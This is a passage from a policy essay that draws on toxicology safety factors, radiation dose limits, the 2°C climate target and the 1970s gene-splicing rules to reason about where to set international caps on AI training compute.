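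How much protection the two factors of ten give together depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Suppose people are typically as sensitive as the animals, with a 95% chance of being less than ten times as sensitive, and the same odds apply to a sensitive person compared with an average one. The chance that a factor of 100 covers both differences is then about 99%, because the two differences are rarely both large. If people are typically four times as sensitive as the animals, with the same spread, the chance falls to about 95%.

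The European Food Safety Authority reviewed its uncertainty factors in October 2026 and kept the factor of 100. Because regulators worldwide use that number, the authority did not change it on its own. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an international expert group re-examine the basis for the number, and that the authority look into methods that use probabilities instead of fixed factors.

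### The benchmark dose

A NOAEL depends on how well the experiment could detect harm. If none of 50 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. A study with fewer animals or doses will usually miss more harm and report a higher NOAEL, which leads to a looser limit. According to Martin and colleagues, some published NOAELs correspond to effects as large as 25%.

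The benchmark dose, which has partly replaced the NOAEL, removes this reward for weak studies. Toxicologists choose a small but measurable effect, such as illness in an extra 10% of animals, and fit a curve to the results at all the doses. They read off the dose that would cause this effect and take the lower end of its confidence interval. For example, the estimated dose might be 40 mg/kg, with a lower end of 25 mg/kg. Dividing 25 by the safety factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.25 mg/kg. A larger study would narrow the interval and probably raise the lower end, so a manufacturer that wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for better data.

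The limit is a judgement with either starting point. The World Health Organization defines an acceptable daily intake as one without "appreciable risk" over a lifetime, but there is no official figure for what counts as appreciable. Martin and colleagues infer from later guidance that regulators have in mind a risk between one extra case in 100,000 people and one in a million. They add that no one can say whether the limits achieve this.

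### Radiation limits without a safe dose

Radiation regulators use thresholds for some kinds of harm. Skin burns, for instance, appear only above a certain dose, so a limit with a margin below that dose prevents them. Cancer is different, because radiation changes a person's chance of getting it and researchers have found no dose below which the added chance is zero. Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model:

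added risk of cancer = slope × dose.

They measure dose in sieverts (Sv), or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). A common estimate of the slope is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. The table applies this estimate to the US limits and natural background levels given in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), and to the worker limit recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body.

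| | Dose in a year | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| US limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| Natural background | 3 to 4 mSv | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| ICRP limit for workers (five-year average) | 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 |
| US limit for workers | 50 mSv | 1 in 400 |

The public limit applies to exposure from licensed activities and excludes natural background radiation. According to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commission chose the limit for workers in 1991 so that their risk of fatal cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in jobs without radiation. By the 5% estimate, receiving the full 50 mSv every year is far more dangerous than most jobs, so the two risks are now comparable only because most workers receive much less.

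If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to reduce exposure even below the limit when this is cheap. US rules have therefore required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). To judge what is reasonable, the NRC puts a price on each unit of dose avoided. The American Institute of Physics gives this price as $5,200 per person-rem, which is 10 mSv to one person. At the 5% slope, this comes to about $10 million for each death prevented. A $100,000 shield that prevents 30 person-rem of exposure costs about $3,300 per person-rem and is worth installing, but one that prevents only 10 costs $10,000 per person-rem and is not.

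### Evidence at low doses

The slope comes mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Above about 100 mSv, their cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. Below that, the added cases are too few to distinguish from the cancers people get anyway, which kill about 20% of Americans even without counting blood cancers.

It would be hard to settle the matter by counting cases, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two groups of people differ only in radiation dose, and researchers follow both until everyone has died. At the 5% slope, an extra 100 mSv would raise the share who die of cancer from 20% to 20.5%, and each group would need about 50,000 people for that difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. For an extra 10 mSv, each group would need about 5 million.

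So when Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, told E&E News that there was no evidence of harm at the US limits, he gave only weak evidence that they are harmless. Laboratory work doesn't settle the question either. Cells can repair damaged DNA, which suggests that low doses may do less harm than the straight line implies, but repair sometimes fails. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv.

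Regulators can be wrong even about a threshold they believed they had measured. They had long treated cataracts as a harm that begins only above a certain dose. Newer research suggests that the threshold is lower than they thought, or that cataracts, like cancer, have no threshold. In 2016 a US advisory council recommended lowering the yearly limit for the lens of a worker's eye from 150 to 50 mSv, but the NRC considers the findings preliminary and has kept the limit at 150.

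### The 2025 order and the NRC's response

In 2015, the NRC received three petitions to abandon the no-threshold model. The petitioners argued that low doses are good for people, and wanted a limit of 100 mSv a year for both workers and the public. The commission rejected the petitions in 2021 because no major scientific advisory body supported the claim as a basis for regulation.

In a May 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. He also asked it to consider "determinate" limits, which would treat any dose below a fixed level as acceptable. AIP reports that scientists disagreed about the model at a public NRC meeting that July. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

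The NRC published its own proposal on 15 July 2026. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), says it would be the most significant revision of the commission's radiation standards since 1991. The commission decided to keep the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It rejected determinate limits for cancer for a similar reason. If a threshold exists, it is probably well below the 50 mSv that workers may receive.

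The proposal would nevertheless abolish ALARA. Operators would instead have to take stricter precautions as doses passed each of a series of fixed levels below the limit. The NRC says the limits would not change, but operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases, and workers could exceed some yearly limits if their total dose over several years stayed within a set limit.

The commission complains that operators and inspectors forgot the word "reasonably". Many operators spend much more than the official price per unit of dose avoided, and some keep reducing doses that are already tiny. But the commission's draft analysis estimates that the change would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, or about $100,000 for each of the country's ninety-odd power reactors. The estimate leaves out benefits the NRC could not quantify.

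The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the commission had confirmed the science while weakening the protection based on it. The criticism is largely right. If risk is proportional to dose, a cheap reduction below the limit still prevents some cancers, so the argument for dropping ALARA has to be about cost and clarity. If the official price had been enforced, operators would also have known when to stop reducing doses.

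The public comment period closed on 31 August. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) reported that the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months". The NRC does not appear to have done so yet.

### Why compute is unlike a dose

A toxicologist can give fifty rats too much of a substance and learn from their illnesses where the dose-response curve starts to rise. The harm is limited to those rats. Nobody can train fifty dangerous models to see how many cause a catastrophe, and even one could harm people who never used it.

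A milligram of pulegone is also the same in every laboratory and every year, so dividing a dose by 100 gives a lasting margin, whereas a margin in compute shrinks as algorithms improve.

A drafter could still adopt the level of caution used in these fields. The table shows the cap that each of several standards from these fields would imply in the running example.

| Borrowed standard | Accepted chance that a run at the cap is dangerous | Cap |
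|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the danger level, divided by 100 | 16% | 10^26 FLOP |
| The 99% coverage that two tens might give | 1% | 10^23.3 FLOP |
| Cancer risk from a year at the US worker limit | 1 in 400 | 10^22.4 FLOP |
| Cancer risk from a year at the US public limit | 1 in 20,000 | 10^20.2 FLOP |
| Upper end of what toxicologists treat as negligible | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19.5 FLOP |

A factor of 100 gives little protection here because forecasters are much less certain about T than toxicologists are about the differences between rats and people. Matching the 99% coverage would take a factor of about 45,000. The strictest standards give caps that nobody could enforce, since a single A100 chip at full speed performs 10^19.5 FLOP in little more than a day. Yet the usual reasons for accepting some risk are weaker for AI than for radiation. A nuclear worker chooses the job and is paid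 for it, and an error harms a limited number of people, while a dangerous model could put everyone at risk at once, including people who never agreed to it.

The no-threshold model applies even less well to compute caps. Radiation scientists know roughly how much harm high doses do and assume that a dose of zero does none, so they only have to estimate the harm from doses in between. Whoever sets a compute cap has to extrapolate upward from small, harmless runs to large ones that nobody has tried, and measuring how harm increases with compute would require a disaster.

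Proportional risk would also undermine the case for capping individual runs. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP would together be as dangerous as one of 10^26, and a million copies of GPT-2's training run would be as dangerous as a single run of 10^27. Governments would then do better to limit the world's total training compute. A cap on each run makes sense only if large runs are more dangerous per FLOP than small ones. That could be true if danger begins at a sharp point, or if it rises gradually but faster than compute.

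ALARA has a different problem when applied to compute. Radiation exposure is an unwanted by-product, so a reactor operator who adds shielding still sells the same electricity, but a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A regulator could ask developers to show that a smaller run would not do the job, but without an estimate of how much risk each unit of compute adds, it could not calculate a price like the NRC's $5,200. Disputes over what was reasonable would probably be worse than in the nuclear industry. The NRC's proposed replacement, which tightens precautions at fixed levels below the limit, is easier to copy, and MIRI's supervised band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP already resembles it.

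### Listing the allowances separately

Drafters of a cap can follow toxicologists in stating each safety factor and its purpose. The example below starts from a danger level of 10^28 FLOP and makes four allowances, measured in orders of magnitude. The typical column uses a mid-range value for each allowance, and the cautious column uses a value with only a 5% chance of being too small. The figures are illustrative, though most come from estimates discussed earlier.

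| Reason for the allowance | Typical | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| The danger level may be lower than the best estimate | 0 | 3.3 |
| Companies may have better methods than outsiders know about | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Tools and prompting may improve a model after training | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms will improve in the two years before the first review | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Resulting cap | 10^25.3 FLOP | 10^19.5 FLOP |

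Adding up four cautious values gives a much stricter cap than any one of them would imply alone, because they are unlikely to all be needed at once. If the four uncertainties are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a cap of 10^21.7 FLOP would carry a 5% risk overall, while 10^19.5 would carry about 0.4%. The same thing happens when toxicologists multiply safety factors of ten, and it is one reason to combine probabilities instead of multiplying fixed factors.

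Separate allowances are also easier to revise. Bennekou and colleagues tell assessors to replace a default factor whenever they have good data about the substance itself, and to explain any departure from the default. Similarly, if inspectors gained access to companies' training methods, a treaty body could shrink the allowance for secret methods and leave the others alone. If the cap were a single figure of 10^24 FLOP with no separate allowances, nobody could tell how much of it to change.

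Lehman and Fitzhugh's hundredfold safety factor has lasted more than seventy years. In that time its stated purpose changed, researchers looked for evidence to fit it, and so many countries adopted it that no single agency could easily replace it. A compute cap chosen because it is a round number could become just as hard to change, and would go out of date much faster.

Drafters should also say how much risk they are accepting. The NRC did this in 1991, when it compared the risk of cancer from radiation with the risk of death in other jobs and described the no-threshold model as a policy choice made without firm evidence. This has not prevented a dispute, but it lets critics challenge the science, the tolerable risk and the cost separately. MIRI is similarly candid in calling its cap a gamble, but a government asked to sign the treaty would also want to know the odds and whether the other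 signatories assumed the same odds.

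## The 2°C climate limit: a target agreed without a known threshold

Almost 200 countries adopted the goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C without knowing where danger begins, and scientists have found no threshold at 2°C. Having a specific number helped negotiators agree, but countries have not cut emissions fast enough to meet the goal.

### From a passing remark to a treaty

In the 1970s the Yale economist William Nordhaus wrote that warming of more than 2°C or 3°C above the average temperature at the time would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* calls this a tangential point in his papers. The range was a scientific estimate, but using it as the limit for policy was a judgement.

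The United Nations climate convention of 1992 committed its members to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but gave no temperature limit. In June 1996, according to DeSmog (2022), European Union environment ministers agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and that policy should therefore aim for carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million. Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* traces the 2°C figure to impact studies in a 1995 report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Such studies can show how harm grows with temperature, but the ministers had to decide how much harm was acceptable.

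The ministers' conversion from temperature to concentration was also shaky. Their ceiling of 550 parts per million was about twice the pre-industrial level. In 2007 the IPCC's best estimate was that a doubling would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, with a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. Staying just under the ceiling would therefore limit warming to 2°C only if the true figure was at the bottom of that range.

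The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) says there is no scientific view that danger begins there. At Cancún in 2010, governments agreed to the 2°C limit and asked for a review of 1.5°C, which small island states wanted because they feared that rising seas would destroy them. *2°C* (2011), a French policy paper, called the limit "a fully political target". It said 2°C was the easiest formulation to understand, but also the vaguest and the least directly binding.

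The review concluded in 2015 that 2°C of warming should not be considered safe, though there was less evidence about the effects of 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement, adopted later that year, kept the goal of staying well below 2°C and added "pursuing efforts" to stop at 1.5°C.

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme said a temporary breach of 1.5°C was now "inevitable". Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming at 1.3°C in 2024 and projects 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, or 1.9°C if governments keep every promise they have made. The outlook has hardly improved in five years.

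### Carbon budgets and their odds

Governments can't set the temperature directly, so they need to know what a temperature limit means for emissions. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming reaches the limit. It works because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide emitted so far:

remaining budget = warming still allowed ÷ warming per tonne.

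Suppose about 0.5°C of warming remains before the limit, and each trillion tonnes of CO2 probably adds about 0.45°C. The budget for a 50% chance of staying within the limit is then 1.1 trillion tonnes. If there is a one-in-three chance that each trillion tonnes adds more than 0.53°C, the budget for a 67% chance is only 0.94 trillion. Climate scientists publish budgets for several such probabilities, so a government can see how much less it can emit if it wants more confidence. The percentages cover only uncertainty about how much warming the emissions will cause, not whether the temperature limit itself is safe.

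A similar statement for compute would name a capability, a date and a probability. For example, it might say that with the methods of December 2026, a run of 10^24.7 FLOP has a 95% chance of staying below the level at which AI could carry out AI research by itself. The running example gives these caps:

| Chance that a run at the cap stays below the danger level | Cap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10^28 FLOP |
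| 67% | 10^27.1 FLOP |
| 95% | 10^24.7 FLOP |
| 99% | 10^23.3 FLOP |

The 67% standard would permit a training run more than twice the size of Grok 4's. A one-in-three chance of failure is easier to accept for a temperature target than for a compute cap, because 2.1°C is probably only a little worse than 2°C, while a run just past the danger level might be catastrophic. The probabilities for compute are also much less reliable, because nobody has observed the danger level for AI, whereas climate scientists can check the link between emissions and warming against a long record.

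### The poker-chip experiments

Stating the odds honestly might make a treaty harder to keep. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups behave when they don't know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lies. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on as many as 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

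Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel would determine it after they had contributed. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. In another ten groups, the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, and all ten succeeded. In the ten groups with an uncertain threshold, players on average proposed 166 chips and pledged 158 in total, but bought only 77. Nine of these groups had no chance of success, and the tenth had a 7% chance and failed.

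The groups failed because each expensive chip cost its buyer more than it returned. Inside a range 100 chips wide, one more chip reduces each player's chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, so each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to others. But the same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. If everyone bought all 20 chips, each player would end with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. When the threshold is known and everyone else has paid, the last chip needed saves its buyer the full €15.

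In general, an extra chip is worth

€15 ÷ (width of the range in chips) + €0.05

to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a study with 500 students, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, checked whether behaviour changes at that width.

| Chips needed | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Result for ten groups |
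|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | One had a 7% chance, and the others had none |

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds, so that players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. Groups that knew they needed $120 succeeded 90% of the time. Groups that knew only a range of $0 to $240 had a 42% chance of success on average, about the same as in an earlier study by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), *On the Provision of Public Goods*. Even a perfectly cooperative group would have paid only $107 with so wide a range, for a 44% chance of success, and the real groups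 paid $101, so their low success rate is poor evidence of selfishness.

Ten groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their average chance of success was 61%, but with so few groups the improvement was not statistically significant. To guarantee success, each player would have had to pay $22 in total instead of the $20 that groups typically aimed for, and only two groups collected enough to do so.

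These were games for small sums among equal players who knew the exact odds. Governments differ in wealth and power, disagree about the odds and can punish one another. The experiments therefore can't show how narrow the range would have to be for a real treaty to hold. But they support the mechanism, since behaviour in the 2014 study changed close to where the calculation predicted.

For a compute cap, the range of possible danger levels covers many orders of magnitude. A government that trains slightly above the cap gets most of the benefit and adds only a little to a risk that everyone shares. In the earlier calculation, the best cap was 10^23.1 FLOP if crossing the danger level did the world 100 times as much harm as another order of magnitude of compute did good. Under the same assumption, a country that kept all the gains but counted only a fifth of the losses would prefer a cap of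 about 10^24.7 FLOP.

Cheating on a compute cap could also spread faster than cheating in the chip game. If danger begins at a sharp point, the risk depends on the largest run anywhere, so once one country has trained at 10^26 FLOP, another gains little safety by staying at 10^24. Fear of the danger level is therefore unlikely to keep countries complying with an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement like that of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that restricted trade with countries outside it. An AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join or broke the cap, which would give every government a definite penalty threshold despite the uncertainty about where danger begins.

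### Weitzman's fat tails

Before accepting such a treaty, a government would want to know how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that it could outweigh everything else. His central result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

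Weitzman starts with a bell curve for future changes in income whose spread nobody knows. People can estimate the spread from past data, but there is always some chance that it is much larger than they estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a curve with fat tails, no matter how many observations there are. He then assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without limit as their income approaches zero. In the tail, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost all its present income to protect the future.

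Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He made the result finite by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, in multiples of present income per person. With his usual assumption about how the value of income falls, the share of income worth giving up to remove the risk is

(chance of catastrophe × value of survival) ÷ (1 + chance of catastrophe × value of survival).

For a 0.5% chance, the answer is 33% if the value is 100 (roughly the usual figure for one human life), 83% if it is 1,000, and 98% if it is 10,000. Nobody knows which value to use, and ordinary data about likely outcomes don't help much.

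Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, such as that zero income is infinitely bad. If that were true, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny its chance of hitting Earth. He also used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which cuts off the tail. Finally, he found that the tail in data on economic disasters in 188 countries was too thin for the theorem to apply. This last argument is weaker, because a country in a civil war can still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world.

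*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions that each give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The chance of more than 20°C is 1.7% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045% under the thin-tailed one. Once Pindyck put a ceiling on the value of an extra dollar, the expected benefit of preventing warming was finite under both. Depending on the ceiling, the thin-tailed distribution could justify more spending, because it can give more probability to moderately bad outcomes.

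Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails* describes another reply, by Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman. They stress that the ocean warms slowly and that the most extreme warming would take a very long time to develop. This gives little comfort about AI, since a dangerous model might cause harm soon after training.

These replies refute the infinite result, but Weitzman had already answered that a finite result still depends on the bound the economist chooses. A compute cap has the same problem. The running example uses a bell curve, which has thin tails. The table compares it with a fat-tailed curve with the same centre and scale, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which suits a spread estimated from only a few forecasts.

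| Cap | Chance of danger at or below the cap, bell curve | Same chance, fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16% | 20% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.13% | 2.9% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 0.003% | 1.4% |

The two curves are nearly equal at 10^26 FLOP, but the cap that carries a 1% risk falls from 10^23.3 to 10^18.9 FLOP, an amount a single A100 chip can perform in about seven hours. A drafter has some grounds for cutting off this tail, much as Nordhaus did with ice cores. Developers have done many training runs near 10^20 FLOP without a catastrophe, though that record covers only past methods.

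A very low cap may have its own fat tail of extreme risks. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. To enforce a cap of 10^19 FLOP, governments would have to control individual chips in homes and offices. The worst outcomes of giving them that power, including permanent dictatorship or war, are as hard to estimate as the amount of training compute at which danger begins.

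## The gene-splicing rules of 1976: starting strict and loosening later

A government that doesn't know how much weight to give an extreme risk can start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence comes in. American regulators did this in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the technique of taking a gene from one organism and inserting it into another. They dropped most of their restrictions within six years, and the disaster they feared did not happen.

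### From a voluntary halt to federal rules

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other biologists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Researchers usually put spliced genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a harmful gene might spread widely and irreversibly. The letter asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg's group admitted it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies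 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that protection "should be greater at the beginning" and should change as methods and risk assessments improved. The conference let most experiments resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, but deferred a few, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

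The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest was an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, scientists handled everything through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The rules also required riskier work to use weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory, and they prohibited some experiments. At first the rules bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

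### What biologists learned, and what the delay cost

Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. Some of the new information came from specialists in infection, whom the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough. These specialists knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

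Research done under the rules provided more evidence. Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of spliced clones without any demonstrated hazard. That record, like a record of safe training runs, covers only what people had tried.

NIH also paid for tests of the danger, and these were more contentious. Opponents sued to stop one, but a court ruled for the government in March 1978. The online magazine Grist quotes scientists at a planning meeting who worried about how the tests would look. One wanted to finish them so that "we can go about our work quickly". Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours. Scientists who wanted looser rules were helping to design the tests that might justify them, which makes the results less convincing. The later record of ordinary laboratory work doesn't depend on those tests.

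NIH then relaxed the rules in stages, which Johnson (1982) lists in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Less containment for most experiments, none required for the safest, and a procedure for later changes |
| January 1980 | Less containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Less containment for work with other hosts, and less paperwork |
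| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still binding on institutions with NIH funding |

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague that NIH make the rules voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 instead for a version that kept them binding.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on that committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the main fault was probably the lack of a clear process for revising the first rules, rather than their strictness. The committee began work on a revision in January 1977, but the new rules took effect only in January 1979, after two public hearings and an environmental assessment. Meanwhile the old rules were, in Fredrickson's words,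 "practically frozen". By 1983 researchers had used bacteria to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon, so the delay may have hurt patients as well as researchers.

In March 1977, an interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said that it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Walters defends the caution, arguing that nobody in 1974 had a firm basis for estimating the harm and that the later good news doesn't make the early worry unreasonable.

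### Quasi-option value

In 1974, the year of Berg's letter, economists worked out the value of starting cautiously. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, studied choices such as whether to build on a wilderness that nobody could restore. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still build later. Arrow and Fisher named this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

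For a compute cap, suppose that a high cap brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 200. A low cap is safe and brings nothing. After the first period, everyone learns whether the high cap is dangerous. The three possible plans are worth

high from the start: 10 + 10 − (10% × 200) = 0

low in both periods: 0

low first, then high if safe: 0 + (90% × 10) = 9.

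A government that overlooked the third plan would rate high and low equally. If it started low and learned nothing, it would have to stay low, because raising the cap would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10. The quasi-option value is therefore 9, the amount the information adds to the value of starting low.

A low start isn't always the best plan, even when the quasi-option value is positive. The table varies the chance of danger and holds everything else fixed.

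| Chance that the high cap is dangerous | High from the start | Low first, then high if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 7% | 6 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| 20% | −20 | 8 |

Starting low is the better plan when the chance of danger is above about 5.3%. That threshold would be 10% if nobody expected to learn anything, so the prospect of learning more roughly halves the risk at which caution is worthwhile.

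### How well the example fits a compute cap

The example applies to AI models because, there too, starting too loose is harder to undo than starting too strict. Governments can lower a cap that proves too high, but they can't recall a model that people have already copied, just as Berg could not have recalled a gene that had spread among gut bacteria.

The example also assumes that researchers will learn whether larger models are dangerous even under a low cap. The gene rules let most experiments go ahead under containment, so evidence kept accumulating. Even so, Fredrickson complained that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "hobbled determination of the actual risks". A compute cap would forbid the training runs that could show whether larger models are dangerous. Researchers could still study existing models and improve their tests and monitoring, but this might not settle the question.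 If the chance of danger is 7%, a low start is worth 9.3 times the chance of learning the truth under the low cap, so it beats the high cap, worth 6, only if that chance is above 65%.

One way to learn more is to allow a few supervised runs above the cap, as NIH allowed risky experiments in special laboratories. Imagine that one such run in the first period would reveal the truth, but that a dangerous model would have some chance of escaping and causing the disaster. With the original 10% chance of danger, the plan is worth

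9 − (20 × chance of escape),

which is positive if the chance of escape is below 45%. If the disaster cost 2,000 instead of 200, the chance of escape would have to be below 4.5%. Biologists could weaken their bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally reliable method, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

A low cap might also become permanent. If governments would raise the cap in only half the cases where that is safe, the value of starting low falls from 9 to 4.5. The chance of learning the truth must also be multiplied by the chance of acting on it. In the case with a 7% chance of danger, an 80% chance of each gives only 64%, just short of the 65% needed.

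The gene-splicing case suggests that restrictions end more easily if somebody has planned how to end them. Berg's letter called for an international meeting early the next year, and that meeting replaced the halt with rules after it had lasted seven months. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in February 1977 the city allowed the research with a few restrictions beyond NIH's. The federal rules had no procedure for revision and took far longer to change. Loosening a treaty could be harder still. The biologists mostly wanted the same thing, but a country behind in AI might want to keep the cap low to hold back its rivals.

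Forgone benefits are irreversible too. Someone who dies during the first period for lack of a medicine gains nothing from a higher cap in the second. If the benefit in the first period were 20 instead of 10, the high cap would be worth 10 and starting low would still be worth 9. Governments that build an inspection system and close data centres to enforce a cap may also be unable to recover all their money if large models turn out to be safe.

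Finally, chips and ideas would accumulate under a low cap. If the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP for three years while algorithms improve threefold a year, and then jumps to 10^26, the first new run could have 2,700 times the effective compute of the largest run allowed at the start. Evidence from before the jump might be a poor guide to how such a model would behave. In the example, if raising the cap after a delay had a 5% chance of causing the disaster even when all the evidence was reassuring, the expected loss of 10 would cancel the benefit of starting low. Raising the cap in small steps, with time for testing after each, would reduce this risk but postpone more of the benefits.

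### When the prospect of learning favours caution

Economists have since found that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that it holds for an all-or-nothing choice in which one option can never be undone and the other leaves both open. In that case, the prospect of better information can only make the irreversible option less attractive. He found the same for a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways and can pave more later but cannot undo any paving.

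The result fails in some other cases, such as Epstein's model of saving, in which people decide how much to spend before they learn what their savings will earn. Better information gives them a reason to save more, because they will be able to use the money more wisely. It also gives them a reason to spend more now, because they will be better off in future. Expected learning increases saving if γ, the measure Jones used of how quickly extra income loses its value, is below 1, and reduces saving if γ is above 1.

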